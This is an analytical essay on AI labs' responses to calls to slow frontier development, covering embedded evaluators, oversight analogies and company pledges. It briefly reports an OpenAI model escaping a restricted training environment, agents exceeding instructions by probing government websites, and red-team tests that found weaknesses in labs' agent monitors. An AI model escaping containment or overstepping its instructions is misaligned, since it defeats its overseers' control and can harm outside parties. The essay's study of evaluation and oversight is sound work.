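Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The company also named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

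METR's terms are the clearest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and can see about as much through the internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors can. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

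These terms are better than the old ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic removed nothing from it, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The right to remove information mattered more in METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because most of the best evidence was removed. METR was free to say so and to state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some removals hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

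Readers of that assessment therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Anthropic's motive for the secrecy is reasonable, since helping other developers speed up would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the company is again choosing some of what gets left out, so embedded evaluators only partly solve the problem Amodei admitted.

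Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to publish much more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough to verify. She wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which are legally and socially difficult to share in private. Outsiders could also judge whether an investigation was rigorous or friendly, which they cannot do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

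Cotra's objection is a strong argument against having evaluators certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker argument against having them check that a company has slowed down, because whether researchers used a new model on the tenth day of a 14-day wait is a question of fact. Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to monitoring compliance with waiting periods and compute caps than with capability thresholds.

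METR's published work at OpenAI has consisted of separate projects, such as a test of GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release and the six-day visit after the Hugging Face attack. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the six companies that have told the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

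### How bank supervision works

Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal agency, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest national banks. Each team follows one bank all year, reads its internal reports, questions its managers, and tests whether its lending and controls are sound.

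The examiners are government employees. Their agency gets its money from fees that banks must pay by law, but a bank can't pick its examiners or withhold fees because it dislikes their findings. It must give them access to its records, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination commits a crime. The agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, remove its executives and, in extreme cases, close it. A senior examiner who leaves the agency must wait a year before taking a job at a bank he or she supervised.

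Anthropic's evaluators have similar access but none of these powers. They can speak publicly about what they find, while the law keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. METR cannot fine Anthropic, but it can embarrass the company publicly, and a company about to sell shares has some reason to care about that. Embarrassment is a weaker threat than a fine, and it works best when the evaluator can publish the evidence.

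Even bank supervision, the stronger system, sometimes fails. Federal Reserve supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them before it collapsed in March 2023. An evaluator inside an AI company could also find problems that the company doesn't fix in time, and would have less power to make it act.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose very large fines. Without that government backing, Karpf expects embedded evaluation to fail as Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron did. Enron, an energy company, hid large debts until it went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen had approved its accounts. Some of Andersen's staff worked permanently in Enron's building, Enron hired several of their colleagues, and in 2000 Enron paid Andersen slightly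 more for consulting and other services than for the audit.

Karpf expects pay to undermine the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he reasons, the money will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic's staff, with the same skills and data, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He also points out that the AI safety field is small, and that evaluators and the people they evaluate often know one another socially.

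The point about jobs is a good one, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to offend it. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, nor depend on it financially or operationally. Those rules are sensible, but they cover only present interests. Future jobs need a separate rule, such as the one-year wait before senior bank examiners can work for a bank they examined.

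But Enron is an awkward example for the argument that government is what's missing, because American law already required Enron to have its accounts independently audited. The audit failed anyway, in large part because Enron had chosen the auditor, paid it, and was one of its most valuable customers. In 2002 Congress set up a regulator for auditors, banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers. Enron shows that making an inspection compulsory is not enough if the company can still pick the inspector and make the relationship lucrative.

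By that standard, Accenture raises harder questions than METR. METR does not take cash from AI companies for its evaluations. Accenture makes money partly by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when they adopt more, and it is investing in evaluation alongside the company it will evaluate. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what information evaluators should see, or how they should report it.

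Anthropic voluntarily went first with embedded evaluators, but in September Amodei called on governments to require them at the other frontier companies. In November, he made them one of his five principles for legislation. Karpf therefore overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself.

### METR's independence, staff and authority

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges first cites METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

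METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models for its research, and Gyges points out that model access is the main thing the labs sell. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but it recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

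METR's rules address some of this. It relies on donations, and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. As worded, that rule doesn't cover investors, so it doesn't settle the point about Coefficient.

A better defence is what METR has published about Anthropic:

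- In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and reported several new weaknesses.
- In May, METR concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

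METR would not have published these if Anthropic had simply captured it. But none of them shows what METR would do if its findings threatened a release worth billions of dollars, and a company can also influence an evaluation earlier, when the two sides agree on the terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) candidly acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise, which is roughly what Gyges worries about. For example, METR offered the companies a "silent exit option".

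Gyges is right about staffing. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people cannot follow everything a company of that size does. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who says that METR and similar groups are "woefully under-resourced" and struggle even to read and answer all the safety claims developers make.

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but suitable evaluators will be harder to find than money. They must be able to spot a model that only pretends to be aligned, and the labs will pay a great deal for anyone who can do that. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also noted that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods. If METR examines one company and Accenture another, two favourable reports may not mean the same thing.

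Gyges considers the lack of legal authority the least of these problems, but it may be the worst one for pacing. Anthropic can ask METR to leave, and METR's staff know it. A company that had decided to break its promise to go slowly would have the strongest reason to end the evaluators' access just when they were most needed. Expelling them would alert everyone else, but it would not stop the training run. Gyges thinks Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

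Gyges also accuses Amodei of making the banking comparison to sabotage regulation. This accusation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request that governments make embedded evaluators compulsory. The comparison is misleading about what Anthropic has set up so far, but it reasonably describes what a law could create.

### What a law could fix

A legal mandate would answer the objections about authority most completely. How far it answered the others would depend on the details.

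| Objection | What a law could do |
|---|---|
| The company can expel its evaluators | Give them a right of access, with penalties for obstruction |
| The company picks and supports its own evaluators | Have a regulator assign them and pay them from a levy on the industry |
| Evaluators hope to work for the company later | Impose a waiting period before they can take a job there |
| The company decides which evidence to remove | Let a regulator read the full report and rule on what stays secret |
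| Evaluators and staff are friends | Require disclosure and bar people with close ties, although the field is so small that this would exclude many experts |
| There are too few evaluators | Provide money for training and salaries, which would take years to have its full effect |

A law that only required each company to have embedded evaluators would not address most of the items in the table. Companies would presumably choose evaluators they found easy to work with, as Enron did with its auditor. If a regulator assigned the evaluators instead, it would need enough expertise to choose well.

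Giving more evaluators deep access would also create more ways for secrets to leak. METR had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A thief who wanted a lab's training methods might find a small non-profit easier to break into than the lab. Anyone who sends evaluators into every frontier company will also have to pay for the evaluators' security.

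EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent. The most useful thing the proposal could include is a way to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

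## Altman's agreement and what OpenAI did

Altman replied to Amodei on 12 September in a four-sentence post. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and wrote that this had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too and that more news would come soon.

Altman endorsed Amodei's aim and the first of his three steps. He did not mention an agreement among AI companies in democratic countries, or talks with authoritarian governments. Like Amodei, he gave no rate, date or limit for slowing down. Using evaluators is the only part of the plan that a company can adopt alone without slowing development, so OpenAI could keep every promise in the post and still train its next model as fast as before.

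Altman added a little over the next few days. On 13 September he said that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile if it preserved confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). ABC News reported that he also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That makes it harder for OpenAI to blame Congress later if the company does nothing, but Altman still gave outsiders nothing they could measure.

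Agreeing to "pace" AI development may commit OpenAI to less than it seems to. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July statement and was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September. Ball wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This was a personal remark, not company policy. But if OpenAI's leaders understand pacing the same way, its models could improve faster every month without anyone there thinking the company had broken its commitment.

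### The August slowdown

OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei called for it. In July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society would have time to prepare for new capabilities. By then, OpenAI had paused its training because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

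In August OpenAI announced a delay to its Astra model and a separate pause in some of the company's training. Early that month it said that it would slow Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about four weeks after announcing the delay. The release was therefore delayed by at most about four weeks, unless the planned launch date had already passed when OpenAI made the announcement.

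OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, so it probably needed updating. But it is hard to hold a company to its thresholds if it is revising them while one of its models may have reached the highest one.

The training pause had a different cause. Altman told TIME, "I think it is a good time to slow down", and blamed research findings that showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause and new security rules on 18 August. Altman wrote on X that the pause covered some of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the two weeks were part of the July pause or came after it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's largest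 planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

According to The Deep View's summary, OpenAI said it would use the slowdown to expand its monitoring of models' reasoning, apply its alignment methods at more stages of training, and secure the research systems where it trains and tests models. It also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since April, well before the Hugging Face attack.

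Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were "a good first step". He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Any company in a race would want such a clause, but it means that the least careful competitor could lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

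In August, OpenAI was the more restrained of the two companies. On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. OpenAI had already begun to do what Amodei asked of the industry in his essay four weeks later.

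### Faster research and a second pause

In the nine days before Altman's agreement, OpenAI announced some of its fastest progress yet. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) lists the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. On 6 September the company said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

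The proof suggests a broad advance in ability, because Pachocki had just written that the company could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but was prioritizing self-improving AI and automated alignment research.

Pachocki wrote this in *An Alien Mind*, his essay of 6 September, which also argued that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted those standards to be widely mandatory and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority. The essay went well beyond the four sentences Altman posted six days later.

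Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that on the day of the essay, OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly speeding up was right for the field as a whole. He thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against dangerous AI, though he warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

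Curi and her colleagues took all this to mean that AI leaders increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow by themselves. OpenAI's record partly contradicts that, because the company had stopped some of its training without waiting for anyone else, though it would find it difficult to stop for long without falling behind.

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company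 said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again.

The pause came two weeks after Altman's post and seems consistent with it, but OpenAI was responding to accidents, whereas Amodei had asked companies to go slowly enough to fix problems before they caused harm. The escape came only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its controls, which supports Adler's complaint that preventive measures were missing. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

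### A limit on how smart AI becomes

During the autumn, OpenAI's leaders shifted from discussing how fast models should improve to discussing how capable they should become. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that OpenAI would discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

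On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed common limits based partly on them. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Faisal (2026) reported that Altman considered the post OpenAI's most important publication for some time, and noted that Pachocki did not say how to enforce the limits.

Publishing the figures put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because they show competitors how far it has got. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, thanked Pachocki and added, "More than Anthropic did!" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic published similar figures twelve days later.

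Altman and Brockman gave OpenAI's fullest statement on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed two principles for shared standards:

- There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable.
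- Before a company goes beyond a capability threshold, it should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient.

The second principle closely resembles the thresholds Amodei prefers. The first is different because it only limits how capable AI becomes, so a company could develop AI at full speed until it reached the limit.

The reason for the first principle also goes further than Amodei's argument that careful people can build AI safely. Altman and Brockman wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that they thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. If they are right,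 solving alignment would not by itself justify building every system that becomes possible.

The essay gives much less detail on practical steps. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, found it less specific than Amodei's plan and noted that it gave governments no role. That is a step back from September, when Altman welcomed federal standards and Pachocki wanted mandatory ones. The omission leaves open who would set the limits and who could stop a company that ignored them, though in a short essay it does not prove that OpenAI opposes regulation.

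In a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would block a company that could not show its safeguards were good enough. It is a fair criticism of the first for now, because the limit it sets can keep moving and will not restrain anyone until somebody decides where it starts.

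On the same day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Altman wrote that he was still excited about the next four years but now had more reservations, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI is going slower

Of these actions, only the promise to admit evaluators comes directly from the exchange with Amodei. Its visible results are modest so far. METR's only published work at OpenAI after September is the three-week test of the company's monitoring.

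The loss figures are less closely connected to the agreement. When Pachocki explained why shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify informing competitors, he linked to Amodei's September essay. Given its timing, the 30 November statement may also have been a response to Amodei. But OpenAI delayed Astra, paused training in August and began moving engineers to security work before Altman agreed. Accidents explain the September pause well enough.

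There is no clear public sign that OpenAI's models are improving more slowly. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) describes the newer model's debut as lacklustre, but weak demand for a product is poor evidence of slower research.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of about 0.76, and an unreleased internal OpenAI model had already reached 0.73. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for the period since February, a drop of 0.03 takes about ten weeks. Another drop of that size would bring the loss to 0.70, the edge of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. If the trend holds, that could happen early in 2027.

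These figures cannot rule out a slowdown. Too few models have appeared since September to show whether the trend has changed, and pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, some of which OpenAI paused in August. The pauses may well have delayed its models. The evaluators Altman promised should determine whether they did.

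## Musk, Hassabis and the companies that did not join

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X within hours of the essay's publication, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Unlike Altman, he promised nothing. He did not say whether he agreed that AI is dangerous, that the industry should slow down, or that companies should admit outside evaluators. Only the last two would require anything of SpaceXAI, the AI division of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

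### Musk's record

Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, so there is little reason to doubt that he thinks it is dangerous. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but that July he announced his own AI company, xAI, which later became SpaceXAI. xAI was too new to have a system powerful enough for the letter to cover, but it added a competitor to a race that the signatories wanted to calm.

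In August 2026, Musk gave a reason to keep building AI quickly. He was speaking at his first meeting with all the staff of Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, which SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He said that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays this from The Information and objects that if nobody can control the result, it should not matter who builds it first. The argument makes more sense if an uncontrollable AI could still have good aims, which its builder would get to choose. But Landymore points out that Musk did not argue that his company should be trusted with that choice.

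On 28 June, eleven weeks before Amodei's September essay, Musk said that he intended to release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). He is not known to have changed that schedule since. If each monthly model counted as significantly better than the last, the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei later proposed would mean that SpaceXAI's researchers were always working with a model two or three generations old.

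Musk also had little to lose by agreeing with Amodei. Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, and it still needs chips for its customers and safety research while it delays a training run. SpaceXAI might even gain, because it could catch up more easily if the leading companies slowed down. In June, Musk thought Grok 4.5 performed close to Claude Opus, perhaps better, but Anthropic already had a stronger class of model, Mythos, so by his own estimate his company was probably behind. He may well have been sincere, but he also had commercial reasons to agree.

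A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued in June, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. This is only his side of the dispute. Embedded evaluators could look into this kind of complaint, but SpaceXAI is not known to have let any in.

Musk's three words still helped Amodei. They made it harder to dismiss the call as one company's worry, and Musk would find it awkward to refuse an agreement on terms he had publicly endorsed. But they are poor evidence that SpaceXAI will slow down without an agreement.

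### Hassabis and Google

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab Google DeepMind, was more guarded. He wrote on X that the details of Amodei's plan needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (13 September 2026).

This fits what Hassabis had been saying for months. At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) wrote up in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology. In July he proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, similar to FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers. His essay, *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, is on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September to study the effects of advanced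 AI. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reported that Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. When Musk said "Dario is right", he was backing a rival's safety plan for the second time in about two months.

Hassabis did not sign the 2023 letter, and he has argued that a moratorium could backfire. Chips and data centres would keep improving while frontier training stopped, so far more people could train a dangerous model when the moratorium ended. The race today is at least among a few companies whose leaders know one another. This is a serious objection to a pause that leaves chip production alone, but a weaker one to pacing, because the leading companies would keep advancing and be harder to overtake. If the leaders really are few and know one another, now is a good time for them to make an agreement.

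Hassabis backed Amodei, but he may not have been able to commit Google to anything. Google announced changes at DeepMind on 5 August in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, has since taken over the lab, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, and by mid-September Hassabis was its chairman. Hassabis therefore probably does not decide when Google trains its next model.

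Other senior people at Google were sympathetic but equally careful. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, told the Financial Times that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. He thought Amodei's idea worth considering, but wanted the companies to discuss seriously how to carry it out. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds a remark by James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, that the only race Google wants to be in is to get the technology right. Any company would agree with that remark, and it leaves open how fast Google will go.

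Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, made a more specific proposal in *The case for reasoning transparency*, one of the institute's first essays. They saw a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to do better. They wanted regulation to help, but thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to have readable reasoning. Their proposal would restrict how companies design models without limiting the pace of development. It would protect one of the best tools for catching misbehaviour, though a model with readable reasoning can still do harm if nobody reads it in time, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

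Google is not known to have promised to slow down or to admit embedded evaluators, but it has tried a different kind of outside check. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) describes a test that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results on private models more trustworthy. This could help establish how capable a model is, but it can't replace an evaluator who can see how the company builds and uses the model.

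### Huang's case for full speed

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the industry's most prominent opponent of a slowdown. Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier companies train on. On 15 September he and Amodei appeared in the same keynote at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," Huang said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

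Huang's reasons appear more fully in a Korean report by 정 (2026), *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. He called safety the top priority but said it was an engineering problem and nobody had to choose between safety and speed. He said companies could manage the risks with good enough test environments and could decline to release a product they had not shown to be safe. He thought the market already kept companies in check.

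The Hugging Face attack supports his point about engineering, since better monitoring would probably have stopped it. But his rule about releases would not have helped, because the harm came from a test, mostly of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The market also offers little protection when the victim is another company that had no part in the test. Safety can also come at the expense of speed, since the staff Anthropic has moved from capability work to safety cannot do both jobs at once.

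Three days after Dreamforce, Huang went further. He told CBS News in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* that technology companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", and he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. His estimate addresses Coxon's warning about the end of the decade, but not Amodei's forecast for the next year, which was about a botnet. Huang put the risk at zero even though his estimate of what AI can do is among the highest. He had said that AI as capable as people across the board had already arrived, and cited Astra as proof.

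In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) sees a change in Huang's position, because he had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. The two statements are compatible if he thinks that companies are generally in control. OpenAI evidently doubted that it was in control when it paused training in September, so it was right to stop by Huang's earlier test.

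Amodei also addressed the commercial worry. He told the Dreamforce audience that people get only 5–10% of the value existing AI could provide, so the market can keep growing while the frontier slows. If so, Nvidia could still sell chips to companies that serve AI to customers. Huang was not persuaded. He pressed Amodei about his warnings in person at the White House, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

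### Meta, Microsoft and open weights

Meta and Microsoft gave no widely reported answer to the September essay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in a manifesto over the summer that he could not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. That is a fair question for Amodei, who has warned of serious economic disruption, although that worry could also be a reason to slow down.

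Zuckerberg's main argument is about who controls AI. Meta favours open weights, which means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he and Huang both fear concentrated control would weaken the United States and empower a few gatekeepers. Open models also help defenders of computer systems, who can study and adapt the same tools that attackers use.

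These are real benefits, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor or recall the model afterwards. Most of Amodei's methods would work at such a company before publication. Evaluators could watch the training, and the company could wait before using the model in its own research. After publication, anyone with enough chips could use the model for research immediately. A maker of open models therefore has to settle every safety question before release, which arguably gives it more reason than its rivals to take its time.

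The newsletter Platformer observed that Zuckerberg's policy proposals fit Meta's commercial interests. One of them is legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Meta would gain less from distillation if the leading labs slowed down.

Not everyone at Meta shares its chief executive's outlook. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI is "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

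Microsoft has said less. Nadella's support for Hassabis's standards body suggests he accepts some outside control of frontier AI, but it doesn't show whether he wants development to slow. In 2023 he said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving fast and stressed the abundance it could bring to everyone on Earth. He is not known to have applied either view to Amodei's plan.

### What the companies have promised and done

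The most widely shared promise, made through the White House, is to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to it. Hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to slow down, and an auditor who sees only selected documents would know much less than an embedded evaluator. Of the companies below, only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have held back any training for safety reasons.

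| Company | Position on slowing down | Promised | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei called for it | Embedded evaluators, a later pretraining run, a 14-day wait before new frontier models help with capability research, an outside auditor | A METR team is at work inside the company; pretraining of the next model is on hold until January |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Embedded evaluators, an outside auditor | Paused some training in August and again in September; outside researchers tested its monitoring for three weeks |
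| SpaceXAI | Musk: "Dario is right" | An outside auditor | No known slowdown or embedded evaluators |
| Google | Hassabis: "direction is correct" | An outside auditor | Piloted double-blind evaluations before the essay; no known slowdown or embedded evaluators |
| Meta | No widely reported reply | An outside auditor | No known slowdown or embedded evaluators |
| Microsoft | No widely reported reply | Nothing known on pacing or embedded evaluators | No known slowdown or embedded evaluators |
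| Nvidia | Huang: "as fast as we can" | An outside auditor | No known slowdown or embedded evaluators |

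## Why rivals find it hard to slow down together

In the second step of his September plan, Amodei asked frontier AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He conceded that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

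If AI companies agreed to slow down, each might do better by breaking the agreement while its rivals kept it. American law may also forbid such an agreement. Inspections and penalties would help enforce it, but they would also help a court find that the companies had colluded.

### The temptation to race

Suppose only two companies, A and B, build frontier models, and each must choose between pacing and racing. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

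| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced.

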